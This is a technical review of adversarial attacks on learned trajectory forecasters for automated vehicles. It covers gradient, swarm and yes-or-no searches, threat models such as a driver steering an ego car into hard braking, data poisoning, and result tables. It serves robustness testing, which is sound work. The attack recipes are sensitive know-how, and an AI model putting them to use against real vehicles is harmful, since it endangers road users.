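# Adversarial robustness of learned trajectory prediction for road agents

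## What a trajectory forecaster does and how it can be misled

Trajectory prediction, or motion forecasting, predicts where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds from where they have been over the last few. Automated vehicles need it because a car that reacts only to present positions brakes late for a driver who is about to cut across its path, or passes up gaps it could safely have taken. Early automated vehicles hesitated so much that they risked rear-end collisions, as Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) recall in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*.

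Most forecasters today are neural networks trained on recorded traffic. These networks can fail badly when someone makes a small, well-chosen change to their input. A forecaster's adversarial robustness is its ability to withstand such changes.

### The forecaster's place in the vehicle

Driving software usually splits the work among modules. Perception finds objects in camera images and in lidar scans, which measure distance with laser pulses. Tracking links the detections of one object at successive moments into a track, a list of positions at fixed intervals. The forecaster turns tracks into expected future positions. The planner uses those to choose a path for the automated vehicle, called the ego vehicle, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a software platform for comparing forecasters, treats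 prediction as a separate module. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) counts it as part of perception, as do the open-source driving systems Baidu Apollo and Autoware. In both arrangements the forecaster works from tracks, so a false track is enough to mislead it, and its errors go directly to the planner.

In the *Motion Prediction* challenge, a public competition run by the robotaxi company Waymo, entrants receive one second of tracks and the matching map, and predict the positions of up to eight road users over the following eight seconds. A forecaster's input includes at least a position for each road user, or agent, at every time step. It may also include speed, acceleration and heading, according to *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024).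 The forecaster takes in the tracks of all agents at once because people on the road react to one another. Some forecasters return a single future for each agent. Others return several, each with a probability, since a car nearing a junction may turn left, turn right or go straight.

The notation is slightly simplified from *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022). Time runs in steps of length $\Delta t$, and step 0 is the present. The history $X$ covers the last $H$ steps, from $-H+1$ to 0, for every agent in the scene. The true future $Y$ covers steps 1 to $T$, and the forecast of it is $\hat{Y}$ ("Y-hat"). A forecaster that offers several futures returns $\hat{Y}^1, \dots, \hat{Y}^K$. The target agent is the one whose future is being forecast, and in most attacks it is also the attacker. The vehicle makes a new forecast at every step, so an attacker who wants a lasting effect has to corrupt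 several in a row.

### Scoring a forecast

Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance in metres between forecast and true position, averaged over the $T$ future steps. Final displacement error (FDE) is the same distance at the last step alone:

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}^t - y^t\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert \hat{y}^T - y^T\rVert$$

Here $y^t$ and $\hat{y}^t$ are the target agent's true and forecast positions at step $t$. Researchers average both metrics over all test scenes. Miss rate is the share of forecasts that end more than a set distance from the agent's true final position. *Argoverse* (2019), which introduced a large driving dataset of the same name, sets this distance at 2 m. Off-road rate is the share of forecasts with at least one point outside the drivable area.

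When a forecaster predicts several futures per agent, its error depends on which of them are scored. Suppose that a forecaster gives a car at a junction a 60% chance of going straight, 30% of turning left and 10% of turning right. The car turns left. The left-turn forecast ends 1 m from the truth, the straight one 15 m and the right-turn one 25 m. The forecaster's FDE is 15 m if we score its most probable future, 1 m if we score the best of the three, and nearly 14 m if we average over all three. All three rules are in use. Zhang and colleagues score the most probable future. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025) averages over 100 equally likely futures. The *STEP* experiments score the best of six, and the literature calls such best-of-several errors minADE and minFDE.

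The scoring rule matters a good deal under attack. An adversarial history (one changed slightly and deliberately to make the forecast wrong) might leave all three futures in place but cut the probability of the left turn from 30% to 3%. The best-of-three score would not change, but a planner that prioritizes likely futures would lose its warning of the turn. Best-of-$K$ scores also fall as $K$ grows, whatever the quality of the forecaster, because extra guesses can lower the smallest error but never raise it.

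Even clean scores, measured on unaltered histories, are hard to compare between studies. Zhang and colleagues report an ADE of 2.69 m for Trajectron++ with a map on the nuScenes dataset, while Cao and colleagues report 1.88 m for the same model and dataset with the same number of steps. Zhang's group drew 100 scenes at random and Cao's used all 150 validation scenes, and the two groups may also have scored the model's multiple predicted futures differently. An attack's effect is therefore best judged against the clean score in the same table.

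### The test data and the models

Robustness studies reuse a small set of recordings. The table lists the usual settings in these studies, including a rate that can differ from that of the original recording.

| Dataset | What it holds | Rate | History | Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | city driving, with maps | 2 Hz | 2 s | 6 s |
| Apolloscape | city driving | 2 Hz | 3 s | 3 s |
| NGSIM | highway traffic | 5 Hz | 3 s | 5 s |
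| Argoverse | city driving, with maps | 10 Hz | 2 s | 3 s |
| Argoverse 2 | its larger successor | 10 Hz | 5 s | 6 s |
| L-GAP | left turns in a driving simulator | 10 Hz | 1.2 s | 1.2 s |
| rounD | German roundabouts | 4 Hz (in *STEP*) | 4.5 s | 6 s |
| ETH/UCY | pedestrians | 2.5 Hz | about 3 s | 4.8 s |

The nuScenes recordings come from dense urban areas in two countries that drive on different sides of the road, according to *nuScenes Revisited* (2025). L-GAP is deliberately narrower. Sixteen people in a simulator turned left before or after an oncoming automated car passed, and that car always went straight. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues request the forecast at the last moment when the car could still stop before the junction, so a wrong forecast is dangerous. Because L-GAP contains almost only left turns, they train their forecaster on both datasets.

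The sampling rate affects how realistic an attack looks. Moving a single past position by 25 cm changes the implied speed by 0.5 m/s at 2 Hz and by 2.5 m/s at 10 Hz, so the same displacement can pass for ordinary driving in one dataset and be physically implausible in another.

Five model families recur in the tests:

- Trajectron++ summarises each agent's motion with a sequence model and the links between agents with a graph network. It forecasts control inputs (the quantities that produce the motion) and derives positions from them, so its forecasts are always drivable.
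- GRIP++ takes positions and headings and returns one future per agent.
- AgentFormer is a transformer, a network in which any part of the input can influence any other directly, so that one agent's position at one moment bears on another agent's at a later moment.
- ADAPT forecasts all agents in a scene jointly and returns a small fixed set of futures.
- Wayformer, also built on attention (the mechanism inside transformers), forecasts one agent at a time.

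The first three date from 2019 to 2021 but are still useful to know because much of the attack literature is based on them. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues were still testing Trajectron++, alongside ADAPT, in 2026.

### Adversarial examples and how to search for one

Adversarial examples come from image recognition, where researchers found that a change too slight for a person to notice could make a network mislabel a picture. For a classifier $f$ and an image $X$, the goal is to find the smallest change $R$ such that $f(X+R) \neq f(X)$.

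A forecaster outputs a list of coordinates rather than a class label, and those coordinates shift a little whenever the input does. A tester therefore has to define failure and limit how much the input may change. Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021) did this for pedestrians in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?* They allowed each past position of one person to move by up to 0.2 m, and the attack succeeded if the forecast brought that person within 0.2 m of somebody else at any future step. Other studies count an attack as stronger the more it raises average or final displacement error (ADE or FDE).

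A small change to the history misleads a forecaster much more when it is chosen deliberately than when it is random. Saadatnejad and colleagues tested one pedestrian forecaster, D-Pool, and found forecast collisions in 7.3% of scenes with unaltered histories. Random noise that moved positions by 20 cm on average raised the figure to 17.6%. Their attack raised it to 88.0% with an average change of about 4 cm.

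The usual way to find such a change is projected gradient descent (PGD). When engineers train a network, they compute how the error would respond to a tiny change in each of the network's weights (this set of responses is the gradient), and they nudge the weights so that the error shrinks. PGD uses the same machinery with the roles swapped: the weights stay fixed and the history moves. Write the altered history as $\tilde{X} = X + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change, and let $C$ be the set of changes that the tester allows, for instance all those that move no position by more than 1 m. Take the loss $\mathcal{L}$ to be minus the ADE, so that lowering the loss makes the forecast worse. Starting from $\delta^0 = 0$, each round $m$ has two steps:

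$$\hat{\delta} = \delta^{m-1} - \alpha\,\nabla_{\delta}\mathcal{L}, \qquad \delta^{m} = \underset{v \in C}{\operatorname{argmin}}\,\lVert v - \hat{\delta}\rVert$$

The first step changes the history by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that worsens the forecast fastest. The second, the projection, replaces the total change with the nearest allowed one. If the first step puts a past position 1.3 m from where the car really was and the limit is 1 m, the projection pulls it back to 1 m. The forecaster then runs on the new history, and the cycle repeats, 30 times in *AdvDO* and 100 times in the 2025 L-GAP study.

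PGD follows the gradient from its starting point, so it can miss a history that would mislead the forecaster more than the one it finds. A successful search proves that a failure exists, but an unsuccessful one proves little, because a longer run or a different starting point might have succeeded.

Saadatnejad and colleagues began this work in 2021 with that pedestrian study, which attacked six forecasters and raised the share of scenes with a forecast collision from 7–16% to 59–90%. In January 2022, Zhang and colleagues attacked vehicle forecasters, limiting speed and acceleration so that a real car might repeat the motion. They reported that their attack raised ADE by 167% on average over ten pairings of model and dataset. Later that year, Cao and colleagues found that roughly one in ten of the histories this method produced still broke a car's limits on curvature, so it is uncertain how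 well the early figures reflect what a driver could achieve.

Later models share this weakness. In the *STEP* experiments of 2025, Wayformer had the lowest clean error of four forecasters trained on rounD, a best-of-six ADE of 1.36 m, but attacks limited to 0.25 m raised it to 10.2 m. Attacks with the same limit raised ADAPT's error only from 1.74 m to 1.82 m. Wayformer's error stays close to 10.2 m whether the limit is 0.25 m or 1 m, and whether the attack targets Wayformer or another model. This suggests that the large increase may come as much from something all the altered histories share, perhaps the smoothing the attack applies, as from a finely tuned change.

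### Who might change the input, and what they would need

Attacks differ in how much access to the forecaster they require. White-box access means having the model's parameters, which let the attacker compute the gradients that PGD needs. Black-box access means being able to feed the model inputs and read its outputs. *DTP-Attack* (2026) needs even less, only a yes-or-no decision on whether the forecast has gone wrong rather than a score of how wrong it is. An attacker with no access can build a substitute model, attack that, and hope the attack also works on the original.

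Most papers assume the attacker is a driver. Zhang and colleagues describe a car that travels straight ahead along a slightly crafted path, which makes the ego vehicle forecast a lane change and brake hard on a highway. The attacker must be near the ego vehicle and follow the path precisely, which in practice probably requires software to control the car. The attacker must also predict fairly well how other nearby agents will move, since the forecaster uses their histories too. Cao and colleagues assume a much better-informed attacker, who knows the model's parameters and every agent's past and future. They justify this with Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows how it works. Results under that assumption are best taken as an upper estimate of what a driver could do.

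An attacker could also corrupt the sensor data without changing how any vehicle drives. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, lists perception inputs among the ways to cause a bad trajectory. This attacker needs a way to fool the detector or tracker, such as patches on objects or interference with the sensor signal, but can then create a history that no vehicle ever drove. The changes can be small. Saadatnejad and colleagues limited shifts to 0.2 m because good systems for locating people already err by more than that on average, so a malicious shift of that size would be hard to tell from ordinary error.

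Altering the map requires write access to the map data, and it can only work on forecasters that use a map. Maps help against false motion. Under the strongest attack in *AdvDO*, AgentFormer's ADE was 3.39 m with a map and 3.81 m without one. But a map also gives an attacker a second input to tamper with.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker secretly adds examples to the training data so that the trained forecaster makes wrong predictions when a chosen pattern appears. This is called a backdoor. The attacker must be able to alter the data before training and later show the pattern on the road, but does not need access to the trained model.

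In the last threat model, the person searching for failures is a tester at the company that built the forecaster, not an attacker. The tester wants the worst case that could realistically occur, and can use the model's parameters, the recordings and the true futures to find it. Zhang and colleagues describe their own attack as a way to discover such cases. A tester has to be stricter about realism than an attacker does, because an impossible motion produces a false alarm that engineers may spend months fixing. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a proposal for standard robustness tests, objects to adversarial evaluation in general because the drop in accuracy may come from implausible simulated motion and not from a real weakness in the model. This objection applies to nearly all published attacks, whatever their threat model, since they start from recorded traffic and alter it on a computer.

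## Choosing the error to provoke and searching for it

Before searching, a tester has to decide which error to look for, because most forecast errors would not change how the ego vehicle drives. For example, if the forecaster wrongly expects a car to drift 3 m to the left, the ego vehicle may brake hard if it is in the lane to that car's left, but it has no reason to react if it is in the lane to the right.

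The simplest attacks make the forecast as wrong as possible in any direction. Others push it left, right, forward or back, or pull it towards a path the attacker has chosen beforehand. Attacks that aim at a collision also need the ego vehicle's path.

### Displacement and direction

To raise ADE or FDE, the search uses the negative of that error as its loss. For a forecaster that returns $K$ futures, Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) average over all of them:

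$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ADE}} = -\frac{1}{KT}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}^{k,t} - y^t\rVert$$

Here $\hat{y}^{k,t}$ is the position at step $t$ in future $k$. Throwing one forecast out of 100 off by 10 m adds only 10 cm to the ADE, so under this loss the search does better with a history that shifts many forecasts at once.

ADE and FDE measure the size of a forecast's error but not its direction. Tan, Wang and Kantaros (2022) object in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors* that a history chosen only to maximise the error may move the forecast into a lane where it endangers nobody.

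Zhang and colleagues had already added four goals that fix the direction. Their measure keeps only the part of each error that points the chosen way, and averages it over the forecast:

$$D_R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat{y}^t - y^t)^{\top} R(y^{t+1}, y^t)$$

The difference in brackets is the error vector from the true position to the forecast one. $R$ is a unit vector pointing left, right, forward or back relative to the car's true direction of travel, which Zhang's group approximates by the line from one true position to the next. Their dot product is the component of the error in the chosen direction. If the forecast at some step lies 1.2 m ahead of the car's true position and 0.9 m to its left, that step adds 1.5 m to the sum behind the ADE, 1.2 m to the forward deviation, 0.9 m to the leftward deviation and −0.9 m to the rightward one.

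Because the errors are signed, they can cancel. A forecast that swerves 2 m left and then 2 m right has an average leftward deviation of zero. The formula also requires one true position beyond the end of the forecast and is undefined for a stationary car, so an implementation must handle both cases.

Zhang and colleagues consider an average deviation large enough to matter if it exceeds 1.85 m, half the lane width in their datasets. They argue that the last forecast position then probably lies in a different lane, and the ego vehicle may decide differently. The argument works because errors normally grow over the course of a forecast.

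This threshold is a rough guide, though, and can miss a forecast lane change. For example, a six-step forecast might have leftward errors of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 m. Its ADE and average leftward deviation are both 1.75 m, and its FDE is 3 m. A car in the middle of a 3.7 m lane has 1.85 m between its centre and the lane marking. The forecast therefore crosses the marking at the fourth step and ends 1.15 m inside the next lane, but the average stays under the threshold. Conversely, a constant leftward error of 1.9 m exceeds the threshold, although the forecast never gets more than 5 cm over the marking. A tester who cares about false lane changes should record the final sideways error alongside the average.

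Half a lane, or 1.85 m, also has no obvious meaning along the road, where a car at 15 m/s covers that distance in about an eighth of a second. *DTP-Attack* keeps the directional formula but requires deviations of 2 m sideways and 3 m lengthways. It also reverses the problem by fixing the deviation in advance and searching, without gradients, for the smallest change that produces it.

### Steering the forecast to a chosen path

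A directional attack still leaves the shape of the false forecast to the search. Tan and colleagues let the attacker specify it. In their motivating example, car A wants the forecaster in car C to expect that A will speed up and move into the gap between C and a third car, so that C brakes or swerves to make room. Let $z^t$ be the position at step $t$ on the path that the attacker wants the forecaster to return. The search then minimises

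$$J(\delta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \lVert \hat{y}^t - z^t \rVert, \qquad 0 \le w_t \le 1, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t = 1$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the history and $\hat{y}^t$ is the forecast that results from it. With equal weights, $J$ is simply the ADE measured against the chosen path instead of the true one. Tan and colleagues let the weights grow with time, because it matters more that the forecast ends in the gap than how it gets there.

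They tested the attack on GRIP++ and on Trajectron++ without its map, using 100 scenes each from nuScenes and Apolloscape. The attack could move each past position by at most 1 m and had to keep speed and acceleration within the limits that Zhang's group had used. The chosen paths were on average 0.9 to 2.7 m from the true ones, depending on the pairing of model and dataset. After at most 100 rounds of search, the forecasts were 0.03 to 0.28 m from the chosen paths, measured by $J$. Adding small random noise to the history instead left the forecasts 1.0 to 2.3 m away.

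The attack also tolerated some imprecision. When Tan's group added the same noise to finished adversarial histories, the distance to the chosen path was still only 0.10 to 0.51 m. However, the noise was at most 2% of the average distance between successive positions.

Tan and colleagues report a clean average error of 0.013 m for GRIP++ on Apolloscape, while Zhang and colleagues measured 1.97 m for the same model and dataset. An average error of 1.3 cm over three seconds is hardly credible for traffic the model has not seen. A difference in units or scoring on training data might explain the low figure, and either could also shrink the reported distance to the chosen path. The comparison with random noise is safer to rely on because both results come from the same set-up.

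The chosen path also can't differ too much from the car's actual motion. When Tan's group chose a much faster path, the forecast fell short of it, and they found that reaching it would require looser limits on changes to the history. Schumann and colleagues likewise judge that targeted attacks often offer a narrower range of outcomes than other attacks. The distances above fit this, since a path 2.7 m from the truth is a plausible lane change but not a U-turn.

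Time is another constraint. Computing one history took 13 to 162 seconds with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each coordinate. Cutting the search to 10 rounds reduced this to 4 to 39 seconds but left the forecasts somewhat further from the chosen path, at 0.08 to 0.36 m. Most of these times are too long for a driver reacting to live traffic. Tan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could compute a library of histories offline and pick one when needed.

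### The search, step by step

Zhang and colleagues use one white-box search, a version of PGD, for all six of their goals (ADE, FDE and the four directions).

1. Draw a random change $\delta$ to the target agent's past positions.
2. Shrink $\delta$ until the altered history respects every limit.
3. Add it to the recorded history, recompute features that depend on position, such as speed, and run the forecaster.
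4. Compute the loss, which is the negative of the chosen error, and its gradient with respect to $\delta$.
5. Adjust $\delta$ with Adam, at a learning rate of 0.01, and go back to step 2.

The search stops after at most 100 rounds and returns the best change it has found. Because the start is random, a tester can repeat the search to look for worse failures.

Step 2 differs from the projection in textbook PGD, which replaces a forbidden change with the nearest allowed one. Zhang's group multiplies the whole change by a single factor between 0 and 1, and uses the largest factor that keeps the history within all limits:

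$$\theta^{*} = \max\{\theta \in [0,1] : \theta\,\delta \in C\}$$

As before, $C$ is the set of allowed changes. It limits speed, acceleration, the rate at which acceleration changes, and how far any position may move. The default maximum distance is 1 m, because a car 1.7 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m lane can move that far sideways before it touches the marking. The search also checks the limits across the joins, using three recorded positions on either side of the altered stretch, so the false motion cannot begin or end with a jump.

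Suppose the search proposes moving three successive positions by 0.4, 0.8 and 1.25 m, and only the 1 m limit matters. The largest single scaling factor that meets the limit is 0.8, which reduces the moves to 0.32, 0.64 and 1 m. Tan and colleagues use a separate factor for each position, which here would keep 0.4 and 0.8 m and cut only the last move to 1 m. The single factor is simpler, and it always produces an allowed history if the recorded one was within the limits. But a violation at one position shrinks the change at every position, so the search may find a milder attack than the limits permit.

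Schumann and colleagues' experiments suggest that this kind of search misses some larger errors. They ran Zhang's method on the left turns of L-GAP with 100 rounds and a 0.9 m limit. The attacked forecasts had an FDE of 5.52 m when the goal was ADE, but only 4.12 m when the goal was FDE itself. A perfect search for the highest FDE would have reached at least 5.52 m. A simple safeguard is to run all the objectives on each scene and keep the worst result for each metric.

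### Misleading several forecasts with one motion

The attack described so far spoils the forecast at a single moment, which makes it a single-frame attack. To make the effect last, Zhang and colleagues extend the search to $P$ successive forecasts and average the chosen error $f$ over them:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} f(\hat{Y}_{(p)}, Y_{(p)})$$

$\hat{Y}_{(p)}$ is the $p$-th forecast in the series and $Y_{(p)}$ is the true future at that moment. The search alters $H + P - 1$ positions, where $H$ is the length of the history that the forecaster takes as input for each forecast.

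On Apolloscape the forecaster takes six past positions as input, half a second apart. To keep its forecasts wrong for three seconds, the attacker has to disrupt six in a row, and the search alters 11 positions to do so. Six separate single-frame attacks could choose six new positions for each forecast, 36 in all. In the multi-frame attack the histories overlap, with the first altered position entering only the first forecast and the sixth entering all six, so a shift that sends one forecast to the left may weaken the effect on the next. Shrinking all the shifts by a single factor probably adds to the difficulty, since a longer altered stretch has more places where some limit can bind.

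The attack is much weaker when it has to mislead the forecaster for longer. In the single-frame attack on Apolloscape, ADE rose by 239% and FDE by 206%, and 53.6% of the deviations exceeded half a lane. When the same motion had to mislead the forecaster for three seconds, ADE rose by 142% and FDE by 127%, and only 22% of deviations exceeded half a lane. The average sideways deviation dropped from 2.49 m to 0.95 m. The three-second figures are a better indication of danger on the road, because a planner acts on a series of forecasts. The attack also has to last three seconds in the example that Zhang's group gives of a false lane change.

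### How far the errors rose

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues attacked GRIP++, Trajectron++ and FQA on 100 randomly chosen scenes from each of three datasets. FQA is a recurrent network that takes only positions as input and returns one future per agent. They ran Trajectron++ on nuScenes both with and without the map, which makes ten pairings of model and dataset. With six attack goals per scene, this comes to 6,000 single-frame attacks.

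| Forecaster | Dataset | ADE, clean (m) | ADE, attacked (m) | Rise in ADE | FDE, clean (m) | FDE, attacked (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | Apolloscape | 1.97 | 7.14 | 262% | 3.18 | 10.74 |
| GRIP++ | NGSIM | 7.29 | 9.24 | 27% | 12.8 | 16.5 |
| GRIP++ | nuScenes | 5.46 | 8.32 | 52% | 10.3 | 15.4 |
| FQA | Apolloscape | 2.37 | 5.64 | 138% | 3.82 | 8.78 |
| FQA | NGSIM | 5.44 | 7.05 | 30% | 9.45 | 12.2 |
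| FQA | nuScenes | 5.28 | 7.83 | 48% | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Trajectron++ | Apolloscape | 1.31 | 7.11 | 443% | 2.28 | 10.8 |
| Trajectron++ | NGSIM | 2.31 | 9.64 | 317% | 4.49 | 16.9 |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 5.31 | 8.73 | 64% | 11.2 | 17.1 |
| Trajectron++ with map | nuScenes | 2.69 | 6.81 | 153% | 5.39 | 11.8 |

Besides the 167% average rise in ADE, Zhang and colleagues report a 150% rise in FDE. The average deviation was 2.03 m sideways and 3.84 m lengthways, and 62.2% of attacks exceeded the threshold of 1.85 m, half a lane's width. That figure appears to include the forward and backward attacks, for which this threshold means little, so the share of attacks that produced a false lane change may well be lower.

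The ten percentage increases in the table average about 153% for ADE and 134% for FDE, somewhat less than the averages given in the text. The average lengthways deviation on Apolloscape is 6.31 m in the text, but the largest such entry for that dataset in the results is 5.49 m. The percentages also depend heavily on the pairings with small clean errors, such as Trajectron++ on Apolloscape. Averaged in metres over all ten pairings, ADE roughly doubled, from 3.94 m to 7.75 m.

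The attack added little error where the clean forecast was already poor. The clearest case is GRIP++ on NGSIM's highway traffic, where clean forecasts lay 5.3 m behind the cars' true positions on average. The attack that pushed them forward only moved them to 3.76 m behind, which made them more accurate. Similarly, in scenes with strong acceleration, such as turns at junctions or stops at a line, clean errors were 31% higher than in calmer scenes, but attacked errors were only 20% higher.

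The target's own motion accounts for nearly all of the effect. When Zhang's group removed half or all of the other road users from the Apolloscape scenes, the attacked error hardly changed. When Tan and colleagues kept only the attacker and one other agent in 20 scenes, steering became slightly less accurate, with the distance to the chosen path growing from 0.22 m to 0.33 m for GRIP++. They caution that this may be specific to their experiment. An attacker therefore has less need to know what the other agents will do. In a test on 75 scenes, Zhang's group replaced the true motion of the other agents during the attack with GRIP++'s forecasts, and the errors were still 95% as large.

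### How the limit on position changes the result

A tighter limit weakens the attack but does not stop it. When Zhang and colleagues let positions on Apolloscape move by at most 0.2 m instead of 1 m, the single-frame attack still raised ADE by 86% and FDE by 80%. The average deviation was 1.31 m sideways and 1.40 m lengthways, and 27% of deviations exceeded half a lane.

Small shifts in the observed positions would also cause errors in a crude forecaster that calculates the velocity between the last two positions and extends it in a straight line. Moving the last position 0.2 m to the left and the one before it 0.2 m to the right adds 0.8 m/s of sideways velocity, because the positions are half a second apart. Over the six forecast steps, this false velocity produces an average error of 1.4 m, and the shifted starting point adds another 0.2 m, for a total of 1.6 m. Opposite shifts of the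 same size along the road produce the same average error.

The networks' errors under the 0.2 m limit are slightly smaller than this, so at least at this size, the attack need not exploit anything peculiar to neural networks. Any forecaster that relies on recent velocity will extend a small false movement into a large false future, but relying on it less makes the forecaster slower to detect real lane changes. With the 1 m limit, the same arithmetic gives 8 m, which is more than any directional deviation in the results, probably because the limits on speed and acceleration constrain the attack first.

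### Why the most accurate forecaster was not the most robust

On Apolloscape, Trajectron++ had the lowest clean ADE of the three models, at 1.31 m compared with 2.37 m for FQA. Under attack, its ADE rose to 7.11 m, above FQA's 5.64 m. The order also reversed on NGSIM, where Trajectron++ went from 2.31 m to 9.64 m and FQA from 5.44 m to 7.05 m.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the information each model uses. FQA bases its forecast mostly on the last two positions, so changes to earlier ones have little effect. Trajectron++ also uses speed and acceleration derived from the positions. These features improve its forecasts on clean data, but changing any past position alters them, which gives the attacker more ways to affect the forecast.

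FQA's advantage comes partly from being a crude model. It mostly continues the last direction of travel, so it has large errors on curved paths even without an attack. A forecaster that ignored the history and predicted that every car would stay put would be immune to false histories, but its predictions would be useless.

The map is an exception to this pattern. On nuScenes, Trajectron++ with its map had both the lowest clean ADE (2.69 m) and the lowest attacked ADE (6.81 m) of the four entries. A driver cannot alter the map by driving oddly, so the accuracy it adds gives this attacker nothing new to manipulate. The attacked error was still two and a half times the clean one, a larger relative rise than the 64% for the version without a map. The map therefore made the model more robust by attacked error in metres, but less robust by percentage increase. The error in metres matters more for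 a planner, which has to keep a physical distance from the forecast path.

The mismatch between accuracy and robustness persists in newer models, as Wayformer's results in the *STEP* experiments showed.

### What later work did to the 2022 figures

Cao and colleagues counted the histories that broke curvature limits and also repeated the search with limits taken from real vehicle dynamics. With these limits, the search raised AgentFormer's ADE on nuScenes only from 1.83 m to 1.88 m, compared with 2.34 m under the original limits. Schumann and colleagues found that the original method, applied to L-GAP, produced motion far beyond what any car can do.

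These results cast further doubt on the 167%, but they do not show that the forecasters are safe. Cao's group later searched over acceleration and curvature instead of positions, and found histories that stayed within the stricter limits and raised the same model's ADE to 3.39 m. The weak result under corrected limits therefore seems to be due as much to a poor search as to a robust model.

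## Testing without the model's gradients and across models

PGD uses gradients, which measure how the forecaster's error responds to small changes in the history. A manufacturer can usually compute them for its own model, but an outsider can't. Even with access to the model, Schumann and colleagues could not attack FJMP directly in the *STEP* experiments, because this forecaster, which predicts all agents jointly, prepares its input in code that gradients cannot pass through. According to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), much of the research still assumes white-box access, although most driving systems are black boxes to outsiders.

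Without the model's gradients, a tester can search for misleading histories using the size of the error or only a yes-or-no answer, or can reuse histories that misled a different model.

### Searching by the size of the error

Zhang and colleagues built a black-box version of their attack with particle swarm optimisation, which needs only the forecaster's output. The tester starts with several random changes to the history, called particles, runs the forecaster on each one and measures the resulting error. Each particle then moves, partly towards the best change it has found so far and partly towards the best that any particle has found. If particle $i$ has change $\delta_i$ and velocity $v_i$, one round is

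$$v_i \leftarrow w\,v_i + c_1 r_1 (b_i - \delta_i) + c_2 r_2 (g - \delta_i), \qquad \delta_i \leftarrow \delta_i + v_i$$

Here $b_i$ is the particle's own best change, $g$ is the best of the whole swarm, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1. The weight $w$ sets how much of its velocity a particle keeps, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ set how strongly $b_i$ and $g$ attract it. Zhang's group used $w = 1$, $c_1 = 0.5$ and $c_2 = 0.3$. With 10 particles and up to 100 rounds, an attack takes about 1,000 runs of the forecaster. The limits on speed, acceleration and position are the same as in the white-box attack.

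On Apolloscape, the swarm produced errors very similar to those from PGD. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small search space. The forecaster takes six past positions as input, so a change consists of only 12 numbers, and the limits keep each within a narrow range. A colour image of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 numbers. The swarm's changes were larger overall, because the gradient steers PGD away from changes that add nothing to the error.

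The swarm search might do worse on longer histories. An Argoverse 2 history has 50 positions, or 100 coordinates, and Zhang's group compared the two searches only on Apolloscape. Matching PGD is also a weak test, since the L-GAP experiments showed that this version of PGD can miss larger errors.

### Searching with yes-or-no answers

In *DTP-Attack*, published in March 2026, Jiaxiang Li and colleagues use even less of the output. After each run, their search learns only whether the error exceeds a threshold, for instance whether the forecast lies on average more than 2 m to the left of the truth. It can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt, so it starts from a history that already succeeds and works back towards the original:

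1. Draw random histories around the original until one succeeds.
2. Move it straight towards the original, close to the boundary where the answer would change from yes to no.
3. Take a random sideways step, at right angles to the line that leads to the original. If the answer becomes no, shrink the step by 5% and try again.
4. Take a step towards the original. If the answer becomes no, shrink the step by 10% and try again.
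5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the progress is negligible or 1,000 rounds have passed.

The sideways steps barely change the distance to the original, but they let the search find places where the boundary is closer to the original. Suppose the attack can change only one past position, and the forecaster predicts a lane change whenever this position is at least 0.4 m left of its true place. The search starts 1.5 m to the left and 0.8 m ahead. It moves straight back towards the original and meets the boundary 0.4 m to the left and 0.21 m ahead, 0.45 m from the original. A sideways step of 10 cm takes it to 0.45 m left and 0.13 m ahead. It then moves towards the original again, to 0.40 m left and 0.11 m ahead, and the distance falls to 0.42 m. Further rounds bring it close to the nearest successful point, 0.4 m directly to the left.

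Li's group tested GRIP++ and Trajectron++ on 100 scenes from each of two datasets. The success rates below are for attacks designed to push the forecast in a chosen direction, which count as successful only if the altered history also passes a check against a vehicle dynamics model. The other columns come from separate attacks designed to cause a large error.

| Forecaster | Dataset | Success rate | ADE, clean (m) | ADE, attacked (m) | Average change to the history (m) |
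|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | nuScenes | 81% | 4.34 | 8.27 | 0.21 |
| GRIP++ | Apolloscape | 76% | 1.66 | 4.68 | 0.29 |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 78% | 3.84 | 8.15 | 0.12 |
| Trajectron++ | Apolloscape | 80% | 1.00 | 4.23 | 0.36 |

Trajectron++ with a map was harder to mislead: only 41% of attacks succeeded, and the average change was 0.45 m.

ADE rose by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2 across the five settings, but these factors mostly reflect the thresholds that Li's group chose. The search aims for an ADE above 7.5 m on nuScenes and 3.5 m on Apolloscape. Once the ADE passes the threshold, the search looks for a smaller change rather than a larger error, so the attacked errors in the table are all slightly above the thresholds. Trajectron++ on Apolloscape has the largest factor because its clean error was the lowest.

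The size of the change is more informative because it measures how close a forecaster is to failure, but the reported sizes are uncertain. Some nuScenes scenes probably have an ADE above the 7.5 m threshold before any attack, so they need no change and lower the average size. Li's group also give the sizes in metres but call them mean squared errors. If they are squared, the typical shift is 0.35 to 0.67 m, not 0.12 to 0.45 m. Li's group do not explain why the attacked ADE of Trajectron++ with a map is 4.05 m, far below the threshold.

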